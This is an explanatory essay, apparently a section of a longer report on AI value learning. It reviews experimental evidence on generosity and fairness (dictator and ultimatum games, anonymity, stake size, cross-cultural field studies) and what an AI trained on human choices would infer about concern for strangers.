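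None of these types is purely selfish, although Andreoni and Miller classed nearly half of their subjects as selfish. Bruhin and colleagues think the difference comes mainly from the prices on offer. Someone who will pay at most 15 cents to give a stranger $1 looks completely selfish in a standard dictator game, where giving $1 costs $1. This distinction matters because an AI could often help outsiders while taking very little from the people it serves.

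The types were fairly stable, with 76% of the students still belonging to the same one three months later. Bruhin and colleagues also used the types to predict who would repay trust in a different game, where one player could hand over control of some money and the other could return part of it or keep everything. Personality, cognitive skills and background explained 5.9% of the variation in people's choices. Adding the predictions based on their types raised this to 34.9%. But the people who were averse to being behind repaid trust about as often as the moderate altruists, although their estimated weights implied that they never would.

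Students are also a poor guide to everyone else. Fehr and Charness collect results from a test in which people repeatedly choose between an equal division and an unequal one, at various costs to themselves. These are four of the samples:

| Sample | Altruistic | Inequality averse | Envious or spiteful | Selfish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 92 students, Austria | 33.7% | 11.9% | 3.2% | 48.9% |
| 885 adults, Denmark | 47.1% | 23.2% | 8.6% | 20.0% |
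| 1,000 adults, United States | 27.5% | 41.9% | 8.3% | 16.6% |
| 2,794 adults, Germany | 13.4% | 64.8% | 14.0% | 5.0% |

Across all the student samples they list, between 29% and 58% of people were selfish, compared with between 5% and 20% in the general population. The gap in Engel's data points the same way, with students giving roughly a tenth of the money less than other people when other features of the games are held constant. Income does not seem to be the reason, since Fehr found that it made little difference to people's social preferences. The other large gap is in dislike of inequality, which is much more common outside universities. The general population therefore cares more about poorer strangers than students do, but it is also more willing to see richer ones lose out. (A different method, applied to two Swiss samples and one Danish one, found more selfish people, between 15%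 and 33%. Dislike of inequality was still the most common type.)

*Meta-Analysis of Distributional Preferences Estimates* (Nunnari and Pozzi, 2022) combined 289 estimates of Fehr and Schmidt's model from 40 articles. On average β was 0.331 and α was −0.467, which give a weight of about 0.5 on a poorer person and −0.3 on a richer one. Fehr and Charness cite a slightly larger version of the same analysis and give separate figures for different kinds of game. Their figures for dictator games imply weights of 0.63 on a poorer person and −0.21 on a richer one. In games where both players make moves and may see each other as opponents, the weight on a poorer person is less than half as large, at 0.27, and the negative weight on a richer one is twice as large, at −0.42.

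All these weights compare one person's money with another's, but a dollar usually does more for a poor person than for a rich one. A high β may therefore partly reflect a belief that the recipient needs the money more. Someone who thought a dollar would do the recipient twice as much good as it would do them could put a weight of 0.5 on the recipient's dollars but only 0.25 on the recipient's well-being.

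### Changing the options

If dictators give out of a stable concern for the recipient, adding an option they can ignore should not make them less generous. *On the Interpretation of Giving in Dictator Games* (List, 2007) reports experiments in which some dictators could take money from the other player as well as give it. Far fewer of them gave anything than dictators who could only give, though many still did not choose the most selfish option.

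Bardsley compared a game in which people could only give with one in which they could only take. In both, the dictator began with £10 and the recipient with £5. A dictator who gives £1 prefers £9 for themselves and £6 for the recipient to £10 and £5. Under any of the models above, they should also prefer £10 and £5 to £11 and £4, because taking £1 makes the recipient even poorer and the dictator even richer. Anyone who would give in the first game should therefore take nothing in the second. Engelmann and Strobel report that about 45% of people gave nothing in the first game, so about 55% gave something, but only about 15% took nothing in the second.

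Engelmann and Strobel partly defend the models. About 45% of people made the most selfish choice available in both games. About 25% equalised the payoffs in the giving game, fairly close to the 15% who took nothing in the other, especially since taking nothing meant forgoing £3 and equalising cost only £2.50. Most of the inconsistency therefore comes from people who chose something in between. They may have wanted a compromise between selfishness and generosity, and judged what counted as generous by the options available. For them, giving £1 in one game and taking £1 in the other could both be ways of being moderately decent.

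Engel's meta-analysis found that letting dictators take money from recipients had no significant effect on giving. Zhang and Ortmann (2014), in *The effects of the take-option in dictator-game experiments*, repeated the analysis and confirmed most of its results, but found that Engel had miscoded the take option. With the coding corrected, the option substantially reduced giving.

How much people leave a stranger also depends on who holds the money at the start. Lehtinen describes an experiment in villages in Bangladesh with about five months' income at stake. Dictators who began with the money gave the recipient 3.7% of it. When the recipient began with the money and the dictator could take it, the recipient kept 32.6%. Dictators could choose any division in both cases, so a person who cared only about the final amounts would have had no reason to treat the two cases differently, but a person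 who believed in leaving property with its owner would have.

### Earned money and needy recipients

Dictators usually divide money that the experimenter has given them. In Engel's data, those who had earned it gave about 17 percentage points less, which is more than half of the average gift. Todd Cherry and colleagues found a much larger effect in 2002, when people earned either $10 or $40 by answering quiz questions and then divided it in complete anonymity. Engelmann and Strobel report that 92% of those with $10 and 97% of those with $40 gave nothing, and nobody gave more than a fifth. Anonymity explains some of this, but many people usually still give when anonymity is the only change.

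Fehr and Charness also describe experiments in which dictators took less for themselves when the recipient had helped to earn the money. The dictators seem to have applied the same rule about earnings to the recipient as to themselves, even when it cost them money. So people may not simply be selfish about their own money and generous with the experimenter's.

People also disagree about which division is fair. Alexander Cappelen and colleagues had pairs of people invest money. Chance decided whether each investment doubled or quadrupled, and each person then divided the joint proceeds. Suppose Ann invests 100 and gets 400 back, while Ben invests 300 and gets 600. Someone who believes in equal shares would give them 500 each. Someone who rewards effort but not luck would give Ann 250 and Ben 750, in proportion to what they invested. A libertarian would give Ann 400 and Ben 600, which is what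 their own investments produced. Cappelen and colleagues estimated that 43.5% of their participants held the first view, 38.1% the second and 18.4% the third.

In Ann's position, a libertarian and a selfish person might both keep the whole return on a lucky investment. Fehr and Charness warn that researchers too often call people selfish for not sharing when those people may think sharing would be unfair. An AI that learned from behaviour could make the same mistake and underestimate how much these people would give to someone they thought deserved help.

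Unlike earnings, need increases giving. When the recipient was a charity or someone else who seemed deserving, dictators in Engel's data gave about 12 percentage points more. Lehtinen reports that fewer than 20% of dictators kept everything in these cases, compared with 36% overall, and more than 20% gave everything, compared with 5% overall. A later meta-analysis by Hamza Umer and colleagues confirmed the effects of both earned money and need. We would expect need to have this effect if people cared about how much good their money did. But in another experiment that Lehtinen describes, dictators gave significantly more when the instructions ended with a reminder that the recipient relied on them. The reminder did not change what anybody would be paid, though it may have made the recipient seem needier.

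### What an AI would learn

On one reading of this evidence, people care about strangers. They give more when giving costs less and when the recipient is poor. Most people put roughly the same weight on a stranger's gain for months, and these weights help predict their choices in other games. If this is right, an AI could learn how much people care about others from one kind of choice and apply it to another. From enough choices at different prices, it could learn that a person puts a weight of 0.15 on a poorer stranger's gain, and infer that the person would accept a policy that cost them 10 cents and gave such a stranger $1.

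On the other reading, people mostly follow the norm that the situation suggests. A person who receives a windfall and a form asking how much to pass to someone else may reasonably conclude that the experimenter expects a gift. A person who can also take money may infer something different, and one who has earned the money has a familiar reason to keep it. Bardsley goes furthest, suggesting that giving in these games may be largely a product of the experiment. On this view, an AI can learn little from a weight measured with a windfall about how the same person would want it to divide wages, medicine or land. It would have to learn which norm people apply in each situation. This is closer to what Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want, but they mean norms that people have agreed on, and the norms in a laboratory may be ones nobody has thought about.

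If the norm reading is right, whoever writes the questions can also have considerable influence over the results. If developers asked people to choose between an AI that gave £1 to a stranger and one that gave nothing, many might choose the gift. If the developers added an AI that took £1, some of the same people might choose the one that gave nothing, and a model fitted to their answers would assign them less concern for strangers even though their values hadn't changed. A careful developer could vary the options and look for preferences that stayed the same, but Bardsley's results suggest that this would work best for people at the two extremes and worst for the large group in between.

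Both readings probably contain some truth. Norms alone do not easily explain why people facing identical instructions differ so much, or why their types predict what they do elsewhere, and a stable weight on others does not explain why people who would have given money take it instead when the options change. If people care about strangers but rely on norms to decide how much they owe them, an AI could safely conclude that most people put some positive weight on a stranger who is worse off. It could not safely assume that 0.15, 0.33 or 0.63 measures that concern in situations unlike the experiment that produced the figure. The uncertainty is greatest where people have no settled norm to follow, such as when an AI must weigh the interests of people who will live centuries from now.

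## How anonymity and stakes change generosity

If people give to strangers partly to follow a norm, they may give less when nobody can find out whether they followed it, and even less when following it is expensive. Both possibilities matter for an AI that learns from people's choices, because people usually rate its answers alone and with very little at stake, while a powerful AI might act on those ratings across a whole economy.

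### Giving in complete secrecy

In most dictator games, Ben never learns who Ann is, but the experimenter knows what she gave. Ann may give to avoid looking greedy, or because she hopes the experimenter will invite her back. To remove these motives, Hoffman, McCabe and colleagues ran a double-blind game in which the experimenters couldn't find out what any dictator had given (*Preferences, Property Rights and Anonymity in Bargaining Games*, 1991).

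Fifteen people sat in room A and 14 in room B. One person in room A became the monitor, who earned $10 for handling the envelopes and checking that the experiment followed the instructions. The other 14, the dictators, came up one at a time, took an unmarked envelope to the back of the room and opened it inside a large cardboard box. Twelve envelopes contained ten $1 bills and ten blank slips of paper, and the other two each contained 20 blank slips. Each dictator pocketed ten pieces of paper, in any mixture of bills and slips, and sealed the other ten in the envelope, so all the envelopes felt equally thick. The monitor then took them to room B, opened one for each person there, and wrote down the contents on a sheet with no names.

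The two envelopes without money further protected the dictators' anonymity. Someone in room B who received ten blank slips couldn't tell whether the dictator had kept everything or had no money to give. Without those two envelopes, if every dictator had kept everything, the experimenters would also have known what each one did.

Of the 36 dictators across three sessions, two thirds gave nothing, and 84% gave $1 or less. Two split the money equally, and one gave $9, perhaps copying an example in the instructions. The average gift was about 9% of the money. Bohnet and Frey's *Social Distance and Other-Regarding Behavior in Dictator Games* uses for comparison an ordinary $10 game in which only 21% gave nothing. Hoffman and colleagues concluded that most giving in these games comes from concern about what other people will think. They regarded the 11% who gave $3 or more as a better guide to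 how many people have a private taste for fairness.

In 1996 Hoffman, McCabe and Vernon Smith relaxed the secrecy one step at a time, according to EconPort's *Social Distance and Other-Regarding Behaviors in Dictator Games*. They first removed the paid monitor and the envelopes without money, then let the experimenters, but not the other players, see who gave what. In the least secret version, dictators wrote their choice on a form and collected their money from the experimenter in person. Gifts tended to rise as secrecy weakened, although most individual steps made no significant difference.

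### Why the average effect is small

In Engel's meta-analysis, double-blind procedures reduce gifts by only 3.6 percentage points, and the estimate is weakly significant. This is compatible with the large drop Hoffman and colleagues found, because their game differed from ordinary ones in more than its anonymity. Their players encountered a monitor, a cardboard box and dummy envelopes, and read that nobody would ever know what anyone did. They might well have inferred that the experimenters expected people to keep the money. Bohnet and Frey cite work by Gary Bolton and colleagues that attributes most of the variation between dictator games to the written instructions.

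Barmettler, Fehr and Zehnder (2011), in *Big Experimenter Is Watching You!*, avoided this problem by changing only whether the experimenter could identify the players. They tested this in three of the most common games and found no significant effect in any of them.

Double-blind procedures also vary in how convincing they are, and Engel's figure averages over all of them. Bohnet and Frey's anonymous game was meant to hide choices even from the experimenters, yet the dictators, economics students in Zurich, gave 26% on average, and only 28% gave nothing. By contrast, Franzen and Pointner (2012), in *Anonymity in the dictator game revisited*, used randomised response. In this technique, a private random event, such as a die roll, decides whether a person answers freely or gives a preset answer, so an observer who sees a selfish answer can't tell whether the person chose it. In two experiments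 with 290 people, it reduced gifts from their level in a standard double-blind game to negligible amounts.

So whether the experimenter can see who gave what probably makes little difference on average, but secrecy that people fully believe in may have a large effect. There is less evidence for the large effect, and it has another possible explanation. If chance could have produced a selfish answer, people have an excuse for giving one, which may satisfy their own conscience as well as an observer. Combining secrecy with other changes, such as the earned money in Cherry's game, can also exaggerate its effect.

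Some people give for private reasons. Koch and Normann (2005) compared a standard double-blind dictator game with a version in which recipients got money without learning where it came from or that there was an experiment. Dictators gave just as much in the second version, although the recipients could not have thought well or badly of them.

### Knowing the recipient, and avoiding knowledge

Bohnet and Frey gave each dictator 13 Swiss francs, or about $10. They kept each dictator's choice secret and varied how much the two players knew about each other. In one version, recipients held up a number so that their dictator could see who they were. In another, they also gave their name, home town, intended subject and hobbies. In the last version, the dictator and recipient stood up and looked at each other in silence for a few seconds.

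| Who could identify whom | Average gift | Gave nothing | Gave exactly half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 26% | 28% | 25% |
| Dictator saw the recipient | 35% | 11% | 39% |
| Dictator saw the recipient and heard some facts | 52% | 0% | 16% |
| Each saw the other | 50% | 0% | 71% |

The groups were small, with 18 to 39 dictators each, and seeing the recipient alone made no significant difference. When each player could see the other, most dictators split the money equally, as a norm of fairness would suggest. When only the dictator knew who the recipient was, gifts were just as large on average but varied much more (see the last two rows). Bohnet and Frey argue that these dictators can't have been worried about a later reproach from the recipient, and gave because an anonymous stranger had become a particular person.

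A few facts about a recipient doubled the average gift, but nobody could report the names or hobbies of most outsiders a powerful AI would affect. This is a worry for any AI that learns concern for outsiders from people's choices. Developers would probably measure more concern if they asked people about one sick child than if they asked about a 1% rise in child mortality.

People also avoid learning things that would make them feel obliged to give. In *Exploiting moral wiggle room* (Dana, Weber and Kuang, 2007), dictators chose between $6 for themselves with $1 for the recipient and $5 for each. About three quarters chose the equal option. Another group was shown only their own payoffs. The recipient's payoffs were either the same as before or reversed, so that the $6 option was also better for the recipient. Dictators could find out which by clicking a button for free, but more than 40%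 didn't. Among dictators whose recipients had the same payoffs as before, fewer than two in five chose the equal option.

Dana, Cain and Dawes (2006) let dictators either divide $10 with a recipient or take $9 and leave, in which case the recipient would never hear about the game. More than a quarter took the $9. This makes little sense if people care only about the final amounts, since a selfish person could keep $10 and a generous one could keep $9 and give $1. But when the recipient would not hear about the game in either case, almost nobody took the $9. The people who left in the first version seem to have disliked disappointing someone who expected a gift, which is different from wanting that person to have the money. In Engel's data, chances to hide a choice or avoid knowing its effects reduce gifts by 7.7 percentage points, about twice the effect of double-blind procedures.

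An AI that learned from the people in the $6 game who knew the consequences would conclude that most of them wanted equal shares, while one that learned from those who could choose not to know would conclude that most didn't. Yudkowsky's proposal would favor the informed group's choices, since it is based on what people would want if they knew more. A reward model has no such rule, and many choices people make about AI systems resemble the uninformed case, because few users find out how an answer affected somebody else.

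Other researchers have tested a subtler form of observation by putting a picture of eyes near the dictator. Nettle and colleagues pooled these experiments in 2013 and found that the eyes made people more likely to give something but didn't raise the average gift. In *Artificial surveillance cues do not increase generosity* (2017), Northover and colleagues carried out two larger meta-analyses and found no reliable increase in either the likelihood of giving or the average gift, so the pictures probably have no effect.

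### When people don't know it is an experiment

People might be generous even in a completely secret laboratory game because they know they are being studied. In Stoop (2014), *From the lab to the field*, some members of the public played a dictator game without knowing they were in an experiment. Three other experiments changed the setting step by step until it matched a normal laboratory game with students. People were equally generous in all four experiments.

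Jeffrey Winking and Nicholas Mizer found the opposite in Las Vegas. In *Are All Dictator Game Results Artifacts?*, an assistant approached people waiting alone at a bus stop, said he was late for a ride to the airport, and offered them $20 in casino chips. A second assistant stood nearby, talking on the phone, and hardly anybody shared the chips with him. Guido Biele objected in a comment at Decision Science News (2013) that people at a bus stop have little reason to think of sharing a gift with a bystander, whereas a laboratory game explicitly introduces a second person who has also turned up to take part. The study therefore shows that people rarely think of giving unprompted, but not how they would divide money if asked to.

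Alain Cohn and colleagues handed in 17,303 supposedly lost wallets in 355 cities in 40 countries and recorded whether anyone emailed the owner. Silicon Canals reports that the rate rose from 40% for wallets without money to 51% for those with a modest amount. People were more honest when they had more to gain from dishonesty. But the money clearly belonged to someone else, so keeping it would have been closer to theft than to withholding a small gift. The study fits the earlier evidence that people treat money differently depending on who owns it, but it provides little information about how much of their own money they would give away.

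### Dictators' gifts at higher stakes

Most dictators divide about $10. Engel also used treatments that varied the amount to estimate how the share given changes with it. In rounded figures, the share is 0.326 minus 0.002 for each dollar at stake. This is about 31% of $10 and 13% of $100, and it falls to zero at $163.

As stakes rise, the share people give is more likely to fall quickly at first and then level off than to fall in a straight line to zero at $163. The largest stake in these data was $130, so the zero lies outside them. Rounding alone makes its position very uncertain, because a slope between 0.0015 and 0.0025 would put it anywhere from $130 to $217. Even within the data, the straight line oddly implies that people would give fewer dollars as they had more to divide. Someone with $80 would give about $13, while someone with $130 would give less than $9.

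*Stake size effects in Ultimatum Game and Dictator Game offers* (Larney, Rotella and Barclay, 2019) pooled only experiments that deliberately varied the stakes and paid real, unearned money. In 18 comparisons from dictator games, higher stakes reduced the share people gave by 0.145 standard deviations. This is a drop of roughly 4 percentage points, since gifts have a standard deviation of about 26 points, judging by how many dictators in Engel's data gave nothing, half or everything. The effect was larger where the stakes differed more. Larney and colleagues fitted a line on which each tenfold increase in stakes reduces the share by another 0.24 standard deviations, or about 6 points.

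The effect of stakes varies a good deal between comparisons. When people divided $1, $5 or $10, higher stakes clearly reduced giving in India and made no difference in the United States, perhaps because $10 buys more in India. The largest effect comes from Bangladesh, in what seems to be the village experiment Lehtinen describes. When dictators began with the money, those with 10,000 taka, or about 100 days' wages, gave a much smaller share than those with 100 taka. When the recipient began with the money and the dictator could take it, the stakes made no clear difference. Each of these comparisons involved only 45 people, but they suggest that large sums make people less willing to give their own money but no more willing to take someone else's.

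*Are People Generous When the Financial Stakes Are High?* (Dwyer et al., 2023) describes an experiment with much larger sums. Two wealthy donors gave $10,000 each to 200 people in Indonesia, Brazil, Kenya, Australia, Canada, the United Kingdom and the United States. On average, recipients spent more than $6,400 on things that benefited others, including nearly $1,700 in donations to charity. The half who had to announce their spending on Twitter were about as generous as the half who had to keep it private.

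These results rule out a collapse in generosity at $163, at least for windfalls. They don't show that people would give away 64% of any large sum, because much of the spending that benefited others went to family and friends. The charitable donations are more like gifts to strangers, and at about 17% they are still several times the share of household spending that Barnett relies on. But the recipients had just received an extraordinary gift from strangers and knew that researchers would look at how they used it, so they may have felt that they ought to share some of it.

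### Proposers and responders

In the ultimatum game, proposers hardly change their offers when the stakes rise. Larney and colleagues found an effect of 0.02 standard deviations across 13 comparisons, and it didn't grow noticeably with the difference in stakes. Offers also didn't drop in Indonesian games with up to about three months' wages at stake. We can learn little about generosity from this, because higher stakes could make proposers both greedier and more afraid of rejection.

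Steffen Andersen and colleagues used even larger sums in villages in northeast India, where pairs divided 20, 200, 2,000 or 20,000 rupees. The largest stake was worth about 200 days' wages. Proposers offered a smaller share when the stakes were higher. Larney and colleagues calculated the difference as 0.27 standard deviations, with a margin of error that includes zero.

Responders changed their behavior more than proposers did. Andersen and colleagues had written their instructions to encourage low offers, so responders received many of them. As the stakes rose, responders became less likely to reject an offer of the same share, and at the highest stake they accepted almost every offer. Rejecting a 20% offer costs the responder 4 rupees at the lowest stake, which is less than an hour's wages, and 4,000 rupees at the highest, which is 40 days' wages.

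Fehr and Schmidt's formula doesn't predict this. Multiplying both players' payoffs by 1,000 multiplies the responder's utility from accepting by 1,000 but can't change it from negative to positive, so someone who rejects 4 rupees out of 20 should also reject 4,000 out of 20,000. Yet most people would accept the larger offer. People angered by an unfair offer may be willing to give up only a fixed amount to reject it, such as an hour's wages, whatever the size of the offer. If so, an AI that estimated α from small stakes and applied it to large ones would greatly overstate how much people were willing to lose to stop others getting ahead.

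If giving away $3 satisfies someone's wish to be decent, that wish alone won't lead them to give more when the stakes are higher. Dictators do give more money when they have more to divide, so this kind of wish can't be their only motive. But they also give a smaller share of the total, which suggests that it is part of their motivation.

### Private ratings and an AI's goal

Raters who compare an AI's answers are in roughly the same position as dictators in the ordinary game. The people the AI will affect never learn who gave which rating, but the company that pays the raters can usually find out. A secret ballot on an AI's principles would be closer to the double-blind game. An AI trained on such a ballot would learn to put much less weight on others than people do in public if Hoffman and colleagues are right, or about an eighth less on Engel's estimate.

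Ratings also differ from most of these experiments because raters neither gain nor lose by what they choose. In *Paying £1 or nothing in dictator games* (Brañas-Garza, Espín and Jorrat, 2024), 1,195 people divided £1 online. Some divided real money, some had a one in ten chance of being paid, and some only imagined the money. Average giving did not differ significantly between the groups, though the imaginary gifts varied less. So ratings with no money at stake may reflect fairly well how people divide trivial sums, but they can't show whether people would make the same choices if doing so cost them a month's pay.

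One could argue that private choices are the right ones to learn from, because they reveal what people want once they have no need to impress anyone. But people's present treatment of one another includes everything they do because somebody might notice. An AI that served only their private wishes could therefore be less kind than the typical person is now. In the terms used earlier, it would fall below "merely typical". A developer who wanted to avoid this could ask people to give reasons for their choices in front of others, although that would also invite them to pretend. (Private raters may feel less responsible for another reason, which is that thousands of others are training the same system.)

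The stakes raise a harder problem, because an AI with real power over the world economy would influence the use of more than $100 trillion a year, while the largest stakes in the games were worth less than a year's wages. If Engel's straight line is extended to larger sums, gifts fall to zero at $163. If Larney and colleagues' line is extended from an average gift of 28% at $10, gifts fall to zero at around half a million dollars. These sums differ by a factor of about 3,000, although both lines fit their own data tolerably well. Neither line is good evidence that people become completely selfish at a particular sum, but with this much uncertainty, nobody can safely assume that people would be as generous with a galaxy as with $10.

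A smaller share could still be a large amount. If people wanted only 1% of a far richer world to go to outsiders, that might be enough to end most of the hardship outsiders suffer today, depending on what happened to the other 99%. For example, giving 1% of the world's wealth to animal welfare would not make up for using the rest in ways that harmed far more animals than are farmed today.

### Would great wealth satisfy selfish wants?

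All the stake-size experiments test what people do when they have more to divide but are otherwise about as rich as before. A powerful AI might instead make everyone vastly richer. In the comments under Barnett's post, one reader asked what selfish spending could look like in a million years, when technology had gone as far as it could. The reader thought that selfish desires would be fairly easy to satisfy once everyone was much richer, and that moral desires would then take most of the resources because people could always use more to pursue them. The reader allowed that this might only be a failure of imagination.

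Barnett replied that people today are far richer than their ancestors but do not obviously give a larger fraction of their income to charity. He called the debate complicated and did not claim to have settled it. The commenter also thought that economic competition favours people who are good at accumulating resources but may leave them free to choose how they eventually use them, and worried more that people would make moral and philosophical mistakes than that they would be selfish. Barnett answered that moral reasoning has usually shaped history less than ordinary economic forces have, and guessed that he and the commenter really disagreed about how much the future would resemble the past.

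A simple model shows what the dispute depends on. Suppose an extra dollar spent on herself is worth half as much to Ann each time her spending doubles, while a dollar given to strangers always matters equally to her, because there are always more strangers to help. Suppose too that the two dollars are worth the same to her when she spends $100,000 on herself. With an income of $90,000 she gives nothing, with $200,000 she gives half, and with $10 million she gives 99%. In this case the commenter is right, and even someone with only a slight concern for others will give away nearly everything once their income is high enough.

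If each extra dollar she gives also loses value in the same way, perhaps because she gives for the warm glow and a second gift feels less satisfying than the first, she gives the same fraction of her income however rich she is. If she gives 3% at $90,000, she gives 3% at $10 million, which matches Barnett's observation about charity. Andreoni estimates that concern for a group grows as its size to the power 0.68, which lies between the two cases. If that held at enormous scales, and if selfish wants faded as fast as in the model, a rich enough person would still give away almost everything. But selfish wants might not fade that fast. A person who wants the best house on the coast, or more influence than their neighbours, doesn't get it just because everybody becomes richer.

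A Dutch field study gives the commenter some support. Andreoni, Nikos Nikiforakis and Jan Stoop sent greeting cards containing €5 or €20, in cash or as a bank transfer card, to the wrong addresses. The Billfold's *Are Rich People More Likely to Return a Misdelivered Birthday Card* (2017) reports that wealthier households were more than twice as likely to return them. The researchers found no difference in social preferences between rich and poor once they allowed for the pressures of poverty and the lower value of money to the rich. If so, wealth can make people behave better without making them care more, because behaving well is easier for them. But returning €20 is a very small sacrifice for a rich household, and the study gives no reason to expect the same household to give up half its fortune.

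This evidence can't settle what people would want with a million times their present wealth. But selfish wants have not run out at the incomes people have reached so far, or rich countries would give away much more than they do. Generosity also doesn't vanish as soon as serious money is involved, since the people given $10,000 did not keep it all.

How much outsiders would gain from the satisfaction of other people's selfish wants depends on the AI's target. An AI that maximised a sum of preferences could direct resources to outsiders without waiting for anybody to donate. Once another yacht added almost nothing to its owner's satisfaction, even a weight of 0.001 on each outsider could be enough to send the resources to them instead. If the target ignored people's preferences about others, as Harsanyi recommended, outsiders would gain nothing, however rich the people whose preferences it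 counted became. Preferences about others are not always kind, either, and someone with everything they could want for themselves might still want other people to obey their religion.

Outsiders are safest when their interests no longer conflict with anything people want. Cheap cultivated meat could remove that conflict for farm animals, at least among people who don't insist on traditional meat. The conflict is harder to remove in Barnett's example of AIs that work better if they can suffer, because anyone still trying to get ahead of their neighbours would always value the extra output.

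## How generosity and fairness vary across societies

Most estimates of how much people value a stranger's gain come from Europe and the United States, which have about an eighth of the world's people. An AI that served everybody would also have to aggregate the preferences of the rest, who may treat strangers differently.

Offers in the ultimatum game vary across societies, though early comparisons suggested otherwise. Students in Pittsburgh, Ljubljana, Jerusalem, Tokyo and Yogyakarta all made similar offers. But in 1996 the anthropologist Joseph Henrich ran the game among the Machiguenga, who practise slash-and-burn farming in the Peruvian Amazon, and they offered much less than the students had.

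### Fifteen small societies

Henrich, Boyd and colleagues (2005), in *“Economic man” in cross-cultural perspective*, set out to learn whether the Machiguenga were an oddity. Twelve field researchers ran ultimatum games with 564 pairs of people in 15 small-scale societies, including foragers, herders and small farmers. The players didn't know who their partners were, and they divided at least a day's local wages. Students offer 40% to 45% on average, usually split the money equally, and reject offers of 20% about half the time. These six societies show how much wider the range is elsewhere:

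| Society | Average offer | Most common offer | Offers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lamalera, Indonesia | 57% | 50% | not tested with real offers |
| Aché, Paraguay | 48% | 40% | 0 of 51 |
| Au, Papua New Guinea | 43% | 30% | 8 of 30 |
| Hadza, Tanzania | 33% | 20% | 13 of 55 |
| Machiguenga, Peru | 26% | 15% | 1 of 21 |
| Quichua, Ecuador | 25% | 25% | 0 of 14 |

Responders varied as much as proposers. More than three quarters of the Machiguenga's offers were below 30%, and responders accepted all but one. The Hadza rejected nine of the 21 offers of 20% or less. The Au and their neighbours the Gnau rejected offers above half about as often as offers below it.

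Dislike of inequality can't explain those last rejections. If Ann offers Ben $6 out of $10, Fehr and Schmidt's formula makes accepting worth 6 − 2β to him and rejecting worth nothing. He would refuse only if his β were above 3, about nine times the average estimate. But in Au and Gnau villages, a big gift creates a debt. The giver can demand repayment at an awkward time or in an unwelcome form, such as support in a political dispute, and the receiver has lower status until then. People there often refuse large gifts they didn't ask for.

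Offers in the ultimatum game can also come from fear of rejection. Henrich and colleagues therefore worked out what proposers would have offered if they had only wanted to earn the most money, given what responders in their society rejected. The average offer was higher than this in every society where they could calculate it, but only slightly higher among the Hadza. In several other societies, the average was just above the highest offer that anyone could reasonably have expected responders to reject, so a selfish but very cautious proposer might have offered the same.

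None of the societies studied behaved as if everyone were selfish. In dictator games, where the recipient cannot reject the offer, the average gift was 32% of the money among the Tsimane of Bolivia, 31% among the Orma of Kenya and 20% among the Hadza. Hardly anyone in these groups gave nothing, which is the most common choice among students. In public goods games, average contributions to the fund ranged from 22% of the money among the Machiguenga to 65% among the Aché.

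### Games that resemble daily life

People often seem to have played the games by rules they already knew. The Orma recognised the public goods game at once and called it the harambee game, after the collections their villages hold to build a school or a road. They contributed 58% of their money on average. Lamalera's whaling crews divide each catch into fixed portions for the harpooner, the crew, the sailmaker and others in the community. A proposer there with ten days' wages to divide may have treated the money like a catch. Successful Aché hunters leave their catch outside the camp for others to find, and take no share themselves.

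The Hadza share meat widely too, but with much complaining, and a hunter sometimes waits outside camp until dark so he can sneak meat into his shelter. Their low offers and frequent rejections look much like this behavior.

These parallels support the view that people in the games follow whatever norm the situation brings to mind. They also make the figures harder to use. An AI that learned only from the dictator game would conclude that the Hadza care less about others than the Tsimane do, even though the Hadza give away much of their food. An AI that interpreted an Au villager's refusal of a generous offer as spite would also be wrong, because the villager wants to stay out of debt.

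### Markets, religion and community size

Henrich and colleagues looked for features of a society that predict its average offer. The field researchers ranked their societies by how much people buy and sell (market integration), how much they depend on cooperating with non-relatives (the payoff to cooperation), and several other features. For each ranking, the researchers stood in a line and compared their societies in pairs, swapping places until everyone agreed on the order. Market integration (combined with the society's size and political complexity) and the payoff to cooperation together accounted for 47% of the variation between societies' average offers.

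*Markets, Religion, Community Size, and the Evolution of Fairness and Punishment* (Henrich, 2010) reports a second round of experiments with 2,148 people in 15 populations, ten of them new. This time the researchers measured market integration as the share of its calories that a household buys, which ranged from zero among the Hadza to 100% in Accra and rural Missouri. Average gifts in the dictator game ranged from 26% to 47% of the stake, with the Hadza near the bottom and the Missourians at the top.

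People offered more where households bought more of their food. Where the share of calories bought was 20 percentage points higher, the share offered was 2 to 3.4 points higher, depending on the game. Christians and Muslims offered about 6 points more in the dictator game and 10 more in the ultimatum game than people who followed a local religion or none. Together, these differences predict that people in the dictator game will give about 23 points more in a society that buys all its food and follows a world religion than in one that buys none and follows no world religion.

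The link with religion is weak evidence, because 89% of the participants followed a world religion and the few who didn't were concentrated in certain regions. That link disappeared when the researchers controlled for continent. The link with markets remained after that test and several others.

Community size predicted rejections rather than offers. In a community of 50, the statistical model predicts that responders will most often accept anything, and in one of 5,000 that they will most often insist on half. The pattern was similar when a third person could pay to punish an ungenerous player. The paper's explanation is that in a small community gossip is enough to keep people fair, while a large one has to rely on strangers who are willing to bear the cost of punishing. (Punishment doesn't always fall on the ungenerous, however, and some people pay to punish those who cooperate.)

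### How far to trust these links

Many of the samples are small. The first study had ten pairs of Kazakhs and 15 of Quichua, and if three of the Quichua proposers had offered half instead of a quarter, the average would have risen by five points. The links also depend on comparing about 15 averages, so one unusual society can change them noticeably. In the second study, market integration accounts for 52% of the variation in average dictator gifts, but 71% without the Au, who buy almost none of their food and still give a lot. The Au were just as unusual in the first study, so their result was probably not an accident.

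Another worry is that the researchers did not all run the same game. Kim Hill explained the ultimatum game to the Aché by comparing it to the way they divide the fat of a hunted animal. John Patton invited the Achuar and Quichua to a minga, a gathering for shared work. In Lamalera, Michael Alvard used packets of cigarettes so that the game wouldn't look like gambling. Some researchers also showed responders fake low offers.

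Henrich and colleagues reply that offers varied widely even when the researcher and the instructions stayed the same. In Henrich's version, offers averaged 26% among the Machiguenga, 34% among the Mapuche of Chile and 48% among graduate students in Los Angeles. In Patton's, they averaged 43% among Achuar proposers and 25% among Quichua proposers. The two groups live in the same community, intermarry and faced the same mixture of responders. This convincingly answers the general claim that the differences come from the instructions. It is less convincing for the Aché's 48%, because Hill's comparison reminded them of a case in which they always share.

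The second study used the same translated script everywhere, checked the translation by having it translated back, and tested every player's understanding before the game. These steps can't ensure that an anonymous division of cash means the same thing everywhere. Henrich's 2010 paper makes this point, arguing that cash and anonymity bring to mind the norms people use with those they have no lasting relationship with. People who shop every day have such norms, while people who deal almost entirely with relatives and neighbours may hardly need any. On this account, people learn from markets how to treat strangers, which is not quite the same as coming to care more about others.

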